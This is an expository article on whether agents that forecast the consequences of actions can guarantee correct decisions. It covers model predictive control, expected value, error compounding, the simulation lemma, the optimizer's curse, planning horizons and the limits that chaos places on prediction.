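# Predicting before acting: can a system forecast the consequences of each alternative and guarantee correct decisions?

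## How an agent chooses by prediction, and what "correct" and "guaranteed" can mean

An agent that chooses by prediction works out what each available action would lead to, then takes the action with the best predicted result. Chess programs, chemical plant controllers, and many robots choose this way, as do people deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The agent needs a world model, which predicts the next state of its surroundings from the present state and an action. It also needs a planner, which searches the alternatives, scores the predicted results, and picks an action. Prediction can reveal a bad option before anyone is hurt, as when a calculation shows that a bridge would collapse. Whether the resulting choice is correct, and whether anyone could guarantee that it is, depends on what "correct" and "guaranteed" mean, and people use both words loosely.

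In the classic statement of this idea, *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives in the model and react to situations before they arose. He had machines in mind as much as brains. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, is an arrangement of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output follows the water level. Craik also recognized that any such model is "bound somewhere to break down" because it differs from the thing it imitates.

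Engineers developed the same procedure separately. From the late 1950s, control theorists planned trajectories by simulating a machine under an initial sequence of commands and then adjusting the commands to improve the result. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2017) cites textbooks on this method from 1966 and 1969. Around 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined planning with a model that the agent learns from its own experience. Learned world models now include video generators such as Google's Project Genie, released in January 2026, which turns a picture or a line of text into a scene that a user can explore, though Mint reported that its scenes began to degrade after a minute. The term "world model" has also broadened, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, states that researchers do not agree on what it means. This section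 needs only the narrow sense that LeCun gives in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, in which a world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state.

### The procedure

The agent first estimates the present state from its sensors, because it can seldom observe all of it. It then lists the alternatives, which may be single actions or long sequences of them. For each alternative, it gives the world model the present state and the first action, and the model predicts the next state. The agent feeds that prediction back in with the second action, and so on. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a rollout, and the number of steps is the horizon. Every step after the first starts from a prediction, so errors can compound. The planner scores the rollouts and picks the alternative with the best score. Then the agent acts, observes what happened, and starts again.

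How much of a plan to carry out before looking again is a design decision. The usual answer in engineering is model predictive control, which chemical engineers developed in the 1970s for plants that changed slowly enough to leave time for the arithmetic. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe how it works. At each moment the controller measures the state $x_0$ and looks for the commands $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that minimise

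$$h(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g(x_k, u_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),$$

while keeping every state and command within set limits. Here $f$ is the world model, $N$ the horizon, $g$ the cost of each step and $h$ the cost of ending up in the final state. The controller carries out $u_0$ only, throws the rest of the plan away, measures again and solves the problem afresh. That looks wasteful, but each new measurement corrects for whatever the last prediction missed. The price is short sight. Anything beyond step $N$ counts only through $h$ and any limits on the final state, so the method approximates a problem with an unlimited horizon that is usually too hard to solve.

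### One small decision and five ways to spoil it

When results are uncertain, the standard way to score an action is by its expected value, the average worth of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, lightly adapted, the expected value of an action $a$ is

$$EV(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\, U(o),$$

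where $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$, and $U(o)$ is what that outcome is worth. The rule is to take the action with the highest $EV$.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to bring a crate of glassware to a loading bay, either down a ramp or by the lift. A safe trip down the ramp is quick and worth 10. If the robot slips, it breaks the crate, which is worth −40. The lift is slow, never fails, and is worth 6. The evidence supports a 0.2 chance that the ramp is wet; the robot slips on a wet ramp half the time and on a dry one never. So the chance of a slip is 0.1, and

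$$EV(\text{ramp}) = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-40) = 5, \qquad EV(\text{lift}) = 6.$$

The robot should take the lift, but not by much. The two options tie when the chance of a slip is 0.08.

With a margin that thin, a mistake anywhere in the procedure can change the choice. The error could be in the state estimate. If a faulty moisture sensor halves the estimated chance of a wet ramp, the estimated chance of a slip falls to 0.05 and the ramp's expected value rises to 7.5, so the robot goes down the ramp. An error in the prediction can have the same effect. A world model trained on runs with new tyres might put the chance of slipping on a wet ramp at a quarter, which again gives an expected value of 7.5.

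A bigger prediction error might do no harm. If the model predicted that the robot would slip on every wet ramp, it would be less accurate, but the robot would still take the lift. Only decision-relevant error matters, meaning error in the features of the state that affect which action is best. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes a related point about video generators, which can produce very realistic futures but still be unreliable for control if they lose track of hidden states or cause and effect.

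Wrong scores can also change the choice, even with the same predictions. If the designer entered −20 for a broken crate where −40 was right, the ramp scores 7 and the agent chooses it. Ranking the outcomes correctly does not prevent this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with the example of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with free hands scores 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, taking the umbrella wins by 5 to 4. If the scores are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same but leaving the umbrella at home wins by 4.4 to 4.

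The list of alternatives may also be incomplete. Perhaps the robot could go down the ramp at half speed with no risk of slipping, for a worth of 8. If that option isn't on the list, the robot can't choose it, however accurately it predicts the results of the other two.

The remaining difficulty is the search. Comparing two alternatives is easy, but twenty steps with two choices at each make over a million sequences, so planners have to simplify. A planner that followed only the most likely branch would value the ramp at the full 10. Gammelli and colleagues note that iterative LQR, which improves a starting plan by repeated adjustment, finds a plan that is better than similar plans but not necessarily the best one, so the result depends heavily on the starting guess. Exhaustive search can be far too slow. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives the example of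 a chess program that is certain to find the right move eventually but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

### Three meanings of "correct"

Suppose the robot does everything properly and takes the lift, but the ramp turns out to have been dry. Its decision was incorrect in the sense that the ramp would have brought 10 and the lift brought only 6. It was still correct in the sense that the lift had the highest expected value on the information available. In a third, weaker sense, a decision is correct if it ranks first under the agent's own model, however bad that model is. These senses should not be used interchangeably.

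A stock case in moral philosophy shows how these senses differ. *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith, 2011) takes its version from Michael Zimmerman. A doctor, Jill, can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, B or C, or do nothing. B will certainly cure him partially. On her evidence, A and C are each as likely to kill him as to cure him completely. In fact, A would cure him and C would kill him. An addition to the original case illustrates the third sense. Jill misreads a trial report and puts C's chance of a cure at 95%.

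| Option | Worth in fact | Expected value on the evidence | Expected value after the misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −25 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | −25 | 42.5 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drug A is best in hindsight, B is best on the evidence, and C ranks first in Jill's own model. A planner that used her model without error would choose C and kill the patient. Even without the misreading, promising a correct decision is awkward. A careful Jill can prove that B has the highest expected value, but if she knows that one of the other two drugs is the complete cure, as she does in Frank Jackson's version of the case, she also knows that B will not turn out best.

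Philosophers disagree about which sense matters most. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, defends a standard based on what a reasonable agent would believe. On this standard, speeding through a junction at night is not justified by the fact that no car happened to be coming. Fred Feldman instead favors the action that would in fact be best. Smith doubts that the drug case can decide between the two standards, because a similar case counts against the evidence-based one. In her example, a doctor knows the possible outcomes of three options but none of the probabilities, and a reliable colleague tells him that the mildest option does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks he could still sensibly choose it, since its worst result is −30, against −110 and −160 for the others. An agent without usable probabilities may also be unable to apply the expected-value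 rule.

Limits on computation raise a version of the same worry. Maximising expected value "does not require omniscience", as Russell and Subramanian put it, but the agent must finish the calculation in time, and no agent does so outside trivial environments. Russell and Subramanian propose a lower standard, bounded optimality, which counts a program as correct if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment.

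### Four kinds of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is that a decision will be correct in every case. An action meets this standard if it does at least as well as every alternative however things turn out, whatever the probabilities. The warehouse robot has no such action, because the ramp is better if the robot stays upright and the lift is better if it slips. Only better information about the ramp could change this, however good the planner is.

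A bound on the probability of failure is a more modest guarantee, and small risks can add up over repeated actions. If the chance of breaking a crate is at most 1% per trip and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one breakage in a hundred trips can be as high as 63%. The bound also usually comes from a model or from past data that may not resemble the future.

A guarantee relative to a model is a proof that the agent will meet its specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. A specification is a precise statement of what the agent must or must not bring about. For example, *Mean-Square Stability of Continuous-Time Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves that a system is stable and that its controller's cost comes exponentially close to the best achievable, provided that the controller's model matches the real system and the horizon and final cost meet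 further conditions. This strong result covers optimality as well as safety, but it assumes a perfect model of a linear system, which engineers in the field do not have.

Last comes the promise about long-run regret, which is how much worse the agent does than the best policy available in its environment. Over $T$ decisions,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (V^* - V_t),$$

where $V^*$ is the average worth per decision under the best policy and $V_t$ is what the agent gets from decision $t$. The typical promise is that $\text{Regret}(T)/T$ shrinks towards zero. This concerns the average and leaves individual decisions unprotected. A regret of 500 over 10,000 trips is only 0.05 a trip, but it leaves room for ten broken crates. Where the environment contains a trap, a state from which no later action can recover the lost value, one early mistake may be enough to defeat the promise altogether.

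The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises similar doubts about the long-run argument for the expected-value rule. That argument relies on the law of large numbers, under which average winnings over many independent repetitions very probably approach the expected value. But people make some decisions, such as choosing a career, only once or twice. Repetitions are also not always independent, since one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. And even an event with probability 1 is not strictly certain to happen.

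Proofs about safety usually concern constraints, and an action can satisfy a constraint without being the best one available. LeCun's description of constrained planners as safe "by construction" could be misread as a guarantee that they choose the best action. A constraint tests each action by itself, whereas finding the best action requires comparing it with all the others. "Never kill the patient" rules out drugs A and C on Jill's evidence, but it does not separate drug B, worth 40, from no drug, worth 0. Similarly, a robot can avoid breaking crates by never leaving its charging station. The best choice can also violate a constraint. If the true chance of a slip were 0.05, the ramp would be the best choice on the evidence, and the robot would break one crate in twenty.

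An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can have difficulty keeping within a constraint. Gammelli and colleagues warn that a controller may find a permitted plan now but none at the next step, just as a driver can obey the speed limit and still reach a bend too sharp to take at that speed. Designers deal with this by restricting where each plan may end so that, according to the model, a permitted continuation always exists.

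## Mathematical results on how model errors become wrong decisions

Mathematical results give fairly exact bounds on how fast prediction errors can grow along a rollout and how much worse they can make a decision, but most of these bounds describe the worst case.

### How errors compound

Suppose a world model's prediction for the next step is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the world has a sensitivity $L$: if two states are a distance $d$ apart, the same action leads to states at most $Ld$ apart. (Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant.) Write $d_k$ for the gap between the predicted and the actual state after $k$ steps. At the next step the world stretches or shrinks the old gap by a factor of at most $L$, and the model adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon$, so

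$$d_{k+1} \le L\,d_k + \varepsilon.$$

If the agent knows the present state exactly, $d_0 = 0$, and repeating the step $H$ times gives

$$d_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $H\varepsilon$ when $L = 1$. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the proof in this form. For a one-step error of 1 mm, the limits in millimetres are as follows.

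| Sensitivity $L$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 64 | 170 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | 137,796 |

When $L$ is below 1, earlier errors shrink at each step, much as a marble that rolls into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it started. The total error never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, here 10 mm. When $L$ is 1, the errors add up. When $L$ is above 1, earlier errors grow at each step, and errors of 1 mm a step could put the prediction 138 metres out after a hundred steps. This happens in chaotic systems and in some everyday ones. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, describe a sensitivity above 1 as the norm for robots that handle objects. For example, a fingertip that lands slightly to one side may miss its grip altogether.

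A mistake about the present state increases the prediction error further. *SJEPA* (2026), a paper on learned models of dynamics, includes an extra term for this mistake, $L^H d_0$. With $L = 1.1$, misjudging the starting position by 1 mm can add nearly 14 metres of error after a hundred steps.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that $L$ can be the smaller of the world's sensitivity and the model's, and extended the bound to random transitions. They also showed that a deterministic linear system can reach the bound exactly, so nobody can tighten it without adding assumptions. The condition on $\varepsilon$ can be hard to meet, because if $L$ is the world's sensitivity, the model has to be accurate at the states it predicts, and after a few steps these may be unlike anything in its training data.

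Actual errors can stay far below the bound. Li and colleagues tested MoSim, a type of learned simulator that predicts one step at a time, on a simulated running robot called Cheetah. Its accuracy over many steps depended on how the robot moved. When the robot moved at random, the mean squared error rose from 0.05 after one step to 0.32 after a hundred and was still 0.32 after two hundred. When a skilled controller moved the robot, the error rose from 0.28 to 11 over a hundred steps, and before step two hundred the simulation became numerically unstable and stopped producing finite values.

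One remedy is to skip the intermediate steps. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the final state directly from the present state and the whole list of actions. On the skilled runs, its error after a hundred steps was only 0.45. They acknowledge that the link between the present and the distant future is harder to learn than the link between one moment and the next. At two hundred steps, twice the longest horizon in its training, the model's error on the random runs was 0.51, compared with 0.32 for MoSim.

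Another remedy is to restrict the model's predictions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) combines a hundred models, where earlier work used about five, and limits the size of the change that each can predict in one step, so a rollout can move away from its starting point by at most a fixed distance per step. This prevents explosive errors, but predictions within the limit can still be wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reviews several such remedies and concludes that none of them eliminates the problem.

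### From wrong states to wrong values

A planner cares about the predicted state only because of what it is worth. The classic result on this is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002. It compares the value of one policy, meaning a rule for picking an action in each state, in the real environment and in a model of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

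$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $s$ is the starting state and $\pi$ is the policy. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the policy's expected total reward in the real environment, and $\hat V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same total in the model. In both totals, a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, where the discount $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The largest error in the predicted reward for a step is $\varepsilon_R$. The largest error in the predicted transition probabilities is $\varepsilon_T$, measured by adding up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state.

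Take a discount of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps and a greatest possible value of 100. Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state at each step. One probability is then 0.01 too low and another 0.01 too high, so $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$, and the bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.02}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 99.$$

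Since every value lies between 0 and 100, this guarantees almost nothing. An error of 0.01 in the predicted rewards would add only 1. Errors about where actions lead are far more dangerous than equally large errors about rewards, because a wrongly predicted state affects everything that comes after it.

Part of the trouble lies in the proof. It adds the full cost of another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so that after a hundred steps the total passes 100%, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead follow the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree. After one step this share is at least 0.99, after two steps at least $0.99^2$, and after $t$ steps at least $0.99^t$, so it shrinks but never runs out. Their bound is

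$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)},$$

and for the same model it gives

$$100 - \frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 49.7.$$

This is half the classical figure, but it is still half of everything there is to gain. A better proof cannot reduce it, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. A machine that yields 1 per step forever is worth 100 after discounting. A model that wrongly gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good values it at about 50.3. The table repeats the comparison for other discounts, again with 1% of the probability misplaced.

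| Discount $\gamma$ | Greatest possible value | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The two bounds are nearly equal for short horizons. For long horizons, the classical bound becomes meaningless, and the tight bound shows that a model with 1% errors can be wrong about almost the entire value.

A small model error can cause a large error in value, but it need not. In the machine example, every error is in the same direction and affects the one transition that matters. If the model had moved the same 1% to a second machine that also pays 1 forever, the value would have been exactly right. In practice, some errors cancel and others involve states of equal value. A worst-case bound doesn't give the average error or the probability of an error of a given size, so 49.7 does not predict how wrong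 a typical model will be.

In another respect the lemma is too generous. As Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out, $\varepsilon_T$ is the largest error over all states and actions, and in practice nobody can measure it. What engineers can measure is the average error on the data they collected. Luo and colleagues give a second version of the lemma that uses this average, but it has an extra term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards up to 1, that term is

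$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi} \approx 28{,}284\,\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi},$$

where $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the two policies' choices in any state. Unless $\varepsilon_\pi$ is below about 0.0000125, the term alone exceeds 100 and the bound is empty. In effect, the guarantee covers policies that are almost identical to the old one, whereas the point of planning is usually to find a better one.

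### When errors do no harm

A wrong value does not always lead to a wrong choice. Suppose every estimated value is within $e$ of the true value. Write $Q(a)$ for the true value of an alternative $a$ and $\hat Q(a)$ for the estimate. Let $a^*$ be the alternative that is really best and $\hat a$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

$$Q(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\hat a) - e \;\ge\; \hat Q(a^*) - e \;\ge\; Q(a^*) - 2e.$$

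The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest estimate. So the choice loses at most $2e$. If the best alternative leads the runner-up by more than $2e$, the agent is certain to choose it, since any other choice would lose more than $2e$. The agent does not know the true lead, but it can apply a similar test to its estimates. If the highest estimate leads the next by more than $2e$, the alternative with the highest estimate is the best.

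For the warehouse robot, the lift is worth 6 and the ramp 5, so the robot is certain to choose correctly if its estimate of each value is off by less than 0.5. With the faulty moisture sensor, it valued the ramp at 7.5, an error of 2.5, and chose wrongly. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. With the model that predicted a slip on every wet ramp, the robot valued the ramp at 0, an error of 5, and still took the lift. An error that raises all the estimates equally is harmless, however large it is, because only the differences between alternatives affect the choice.

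Lobel and Parr apply the same argument to whole policies. An agent that follows its model's optimal policy in the real world loses at most twice the value error. With a discount of 0.99 and a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, this limit is $2 \times 49.7 = 99.5$ out of 100, which rules out almost no policy. Limiting the loss to 10 would require a model almost twenty times as accurate, misplacing no more than about 0.05% of the probability at each step, though robots with one clear best option can manage with a much less accurate model.

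### The optimizer's curse

The $2e$ rule applies only when the errors have a hard limit. Often an agent only has estimates that are right on average, too high in some cases and too low in others. An agent that picks the highest of these estimates is more likely to pick one that is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect in business decisions, where managers rank projects by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they chose.

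Suppose ten options are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the option with the highest estimate falls short of its estimate by an average of 1.54. This shortfall grows as more options are compared, from 0.85 with three options to 2.5 with a hundred and 3.2 with a thousand.

When the options are equally good, the optimizer's curse makes the decision maker expect too much from the chosen option but doesn't make the choice worse. The curse also weakens as the options' true values move apart, because the best option then tends to be chosen for its true value rather than for an error in its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulated figures they had published on this point, but the corrected figures showed the same pattern.

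The curse does more harm when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the robot knows that the lift is worth exactly 6, and its designers add nine experimental routes, each actually worth 5, whose estimated values have a standard deviation of 1. A single experimental route would look better than the lift 16% of the time. With nine, at least one looks better 79% of the time, and the robot then chooses an experimental route and loses 1. A longer list of alternatives is less likely to omit a good one, such as the half-speed trip down the ramp, but it also makes the robot more likely to choose a worse one because its value was overestimated.

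Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods before comparing them. In the simplest case the adjusted estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - m),$$

where $x$ is the raw estimate, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its error, $m$ the average true worth of options of this kind, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of their true worths. If past experience suggests that new routes are worth 5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fraction is 0.2. An estimate of 6.5 then shrinks to 5.3, and the robot takes the lift. The noisier the estimate, the more it shrinks. The adjustment is only as good as the values of $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, though, and for a new kind of option there may be little experience to base them on.

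### Planners that find their model's mistakes

A planner faces a more severe version of the curse because it may compare over a million sequences of actions. If all the sequences were equally good and the errors in their estimated values were independent, the highest estimate would average nearly five standard deviations above the true value. Many sequences share steps, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the effect. But a planner keeps adjusting a plan in whatever direction raises the predicted score, rather than drawing sequences at random, so it can move toward a flaw in the model that raises the score just as it would move toward a real improvement.

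A model that is accurate on average can still lead to wrong decisions, because a planner may choose actions where the model is wrong. Suppose a model of a building is right about 99% of the walls but has a gap where one real wall stands. A robot that wandered about would seldom reach that spot, but a planner looking for the shortest route to the far side will send the robot into that wall every time. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make the same point and regard average accuracy as the wrong goal for training a simulator. They also describe the opposite case, a model that ignores the static on a television in the background. It predicts the scene badly, but if the static affects no rewards, the model still estimates the value of every policy correctly.

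Dann and colleagues propose to train the model against an adversary. One player chooses the model $\hat M$, and the other looks for the policy $\pi$ whose value in the model differs most from its value in the real world $M$:

$$\min_{\hat M}\,\max_{\pi}\,\left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\right|.$$

If training brings the largest gap down to $e$, the $2e$ rule applies to every policy that the adversary could have chosen, including the one the planner will pick. Average accuracy cannot guarantee this. Dann and colleagues also proved that finding the worst policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the model's one-step error, so the search that exploits the model's mistakes can also locate them. However, someone has to collect observations at the gap in the wall to discover that it is false, and for some mistakes that means causing the accident that the model was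 supposed to prevent.

Designers can also combine several models and penalise plans for which the models' predictions differ, or plans that lead away from the available data. These penalties help against errors that make the predictions differ, but not if all the models were trained on the same data and share the same mistake. They may also rule out good plans just because they are unfamiliar.

### Why looking less far ahead can help

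With a perfect model, planning over a longer horizon never makes the plan worse, but with a model estimated from data it can. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a policy found with a shorter horizon can be better than one found with the true horizon, even when both are evaluated over the true horizon.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A curve with too many adjustable parameters passes through every data point but predicts new ones badly, because it has fitted the noise. They proved that the planning horizon controls the complexity of the policies an agent can end up with, much as the number of parameters controls the complexity of a curve. An agent that looks only one step ahead and knows the immediate rewards does not use predicted transitions, so errors in them cannot affect its choices.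 As the horizon grows, the best policy depends on more of the model, including the parts based on little data.

Lobel and Parr's bound gives a cruder version of the trade-off. Suppose the true discount is 0.99 but the agent plans with a lower one. It can then lose value because it neglects later rewards and because its model is wrong. The first loss is at most the difference between the greatest possible values at the two discounts, and the second is at most twice the value error at the lower discount.

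| Discount used in planning | Most that neglect can cost | Most that a 1% model error can cost | Total with a 1% error | Total with a 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 1.7 | 91.7 | 90.2 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 6.4 | 86.4 | 80.7 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 32.9 | 82.9 | 54.7 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 18.0 |

With the poor model, the guarantee is best at a discount of about 0.98, which halves the effective horizon from a hundred steps to fifty. With the better model, the full horizon gives a much better guarantee than shorter ones. These figures are all worst-case totals, and those for the poor model are too large to be very reassuring. The table therefore shows why the best horizon depends on the model's accuracy, but not which horizon is right for any real system. A short horizon can miss a trap just beyond it, but some researchers still keep rollouts in a learned model to fewer than ten steps.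 Luo and colleagues attribute this to the quadratic growth of value error.

### Whether an agent needs a model at all

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that an agent can do without prediction. He proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need an internal copy that may be wrong. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues acknowledge that later systems largely supported his view, since agents trained without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks. But they also proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, whether or not its designers intended it.

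In their theorem the agent receives a goal made up of steps to complete in order, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, $n$. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe which action the agent chooses for each goal can then work out an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

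$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the robot has to go down a wet ramp a hundred times and must choose between two goals, slipping at most thirty times or slipping more than thirty times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A competent robot chooses the more likely goal, which shows whether it will probably slip more than thirty times. By changing the threshold and noting where the robot switches goals, an observer can estimate the chance of a slip, even if the robot never represented that chance as a number.

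This answers only part of Brooks's objection. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but Richens and colleagues state that it does not show the agent using it to plan. They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities. Brooks's advice to keep looking at the world is sound even for agents that do plan, as model predictive control shows. However, the theorem does imply that if an environment is too complex for an agent to learn how it works, no training method can make the agent reliably competent at long tasks there.

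An agent that always fails at even one goal does not meet the definition of competence. Richens and colleagues therefore tested their method on agents that failed completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem.

The original proof also covers only agents that see the whole state and never act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions for $\delta$ below one half, but acknowledges an odd consequence. After the first choice, the agent can achieve the goals in the proof as well as possible by moving at random, since it has unlimited time. The theorem might fail if slowness were penalized. It does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead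 of the true state, because an agent that sees nothing can then be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

Relative to an event's probability, the error bound is also weakest for rare events, where accuracy matters most for safety. For an agent that is competent at goals of depth 101 with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with a probability of 0.5 and at most 0.015 for one with a probability of 0.01. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's choices may be consistent with the event never happening. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with limited competence need not learn such rare transitions. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001 for the rarer event, the agent would have to be competent at goals about 22,000 steps deep. Yet in Lobel and Parr's example, a mistake about a 1% event changed the value of a machine by half.

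Finally, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from every state to every other. Their proof needs this because the robot must be able to return to the ramp and try again after each slip. The assumption excludes irreversible changes, which include most of the accidents that people would want an agent to foresee. For example, a warehouse full of glassware does not satisfy it, because no sequence of actions can repair a broken crate.

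## Mathematical limits on prediction from chaos and computation

A more accurate world model reduces the errors described so far, but even a perfect one has limits. In a chaotic system, a tiny error about the present state eventually ruins the forecast. An agent that predicts what a computer program will do can know the present state exactly, but the calculation may take too long or never end.

### Chaos and the length of a forecast

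The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, simulated three simplified equations for a fluid heated from below. The equations contain nothing random, but their solutions almost never settled into a repeating pattern, and nearly identical starting states led to very different later ones. This combination of fixed rules and extreme sensitivity to the starting state is now called chaos.

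Lorenz illustrated chaos with a simple rule for numbers between 0 and 1. The rule doubles the number and, if the number was above a half, subtracts the result from 2. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.8 after ten steps and 0.4 after eleven. Starting from 0.3001, it gives 0.6976 and 0.6048. The gap doubles at every step, from 0.0001 to more than 0.2, and after that neither sequence can be used to predict the other. In the terms of the previous section, the sensitivity $L$ is 2 and the one-step error is zero, so all the error comes from misjudging the starting state.

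The same reasoning gives a formula for how long a forecast stays usable. If a small initial error $e_0$ grows at a steady rate $\lambda$, it reaches $e_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after a time $t$. The forecast is usable until the error reaches the largest value $E$ that the user can tolerate. Setting $e_0 e^{\lambda T} = E$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{E}{e_0} = \tau \log_2\frac{E}{e_0},$$

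where $\tau$ is the time an error takes to double. For the atmosphere, Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, cites simulations in which small errors doubled every two to four days. The table shows how many days a temperature forecast would last if the user could tolerate an error of 4°C.

| Initial error | Doubling in 2 days | Doubling in 3 days | Doubling in 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 4 | 6 | 8 |
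| 0.1°C | 10.6 | 16 | 21.3 |
| 0.01°C | 17.3 | 25.9 | 34.6 |
| 0.001°C | 23.9 | 35.9 | 47.9 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by 3.3 doubling times, or about ten days if errors double every three days. A sixty-day forecast would require measurements accurate to four millionths of a degree. These figures are rough because errors grow more slowly once they are large and some states of the atmosphere are more predictable than others. Forecasters estimate how predictable a given state is by running about fifty forecasts from slightly different starting states and measuring how far the forecasts diverge.

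### Lorenz's stronger claim

The formula sets no upper limit on $T$, so with good enough measurements a forecast could reach any distance ahead. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids have such a limit. Within a finite time, two almost identical states of such a fluid become as different as two states picked at random, and making the initial difference smaller does not lengthen that time.

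The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains how this could happen. A storm system contains clouds, and the clouds contain smaller eddies. Errors in the small features grow faster than errors in the large ones, and then spread to them. Suppose a weather model with perfect observations can forecast storms seven days ahead, and its owners buy a computer that can represent details half the size. Errors in the new details grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only 3.5 days. Halving the size again adds 1.75 days, and the total approaches

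$$7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + \dots = 14 \text{ days}.$$

The tenth halving of the initial error adds about ten minutes, whereas under the logarithmic formula it would add as much time as the first.

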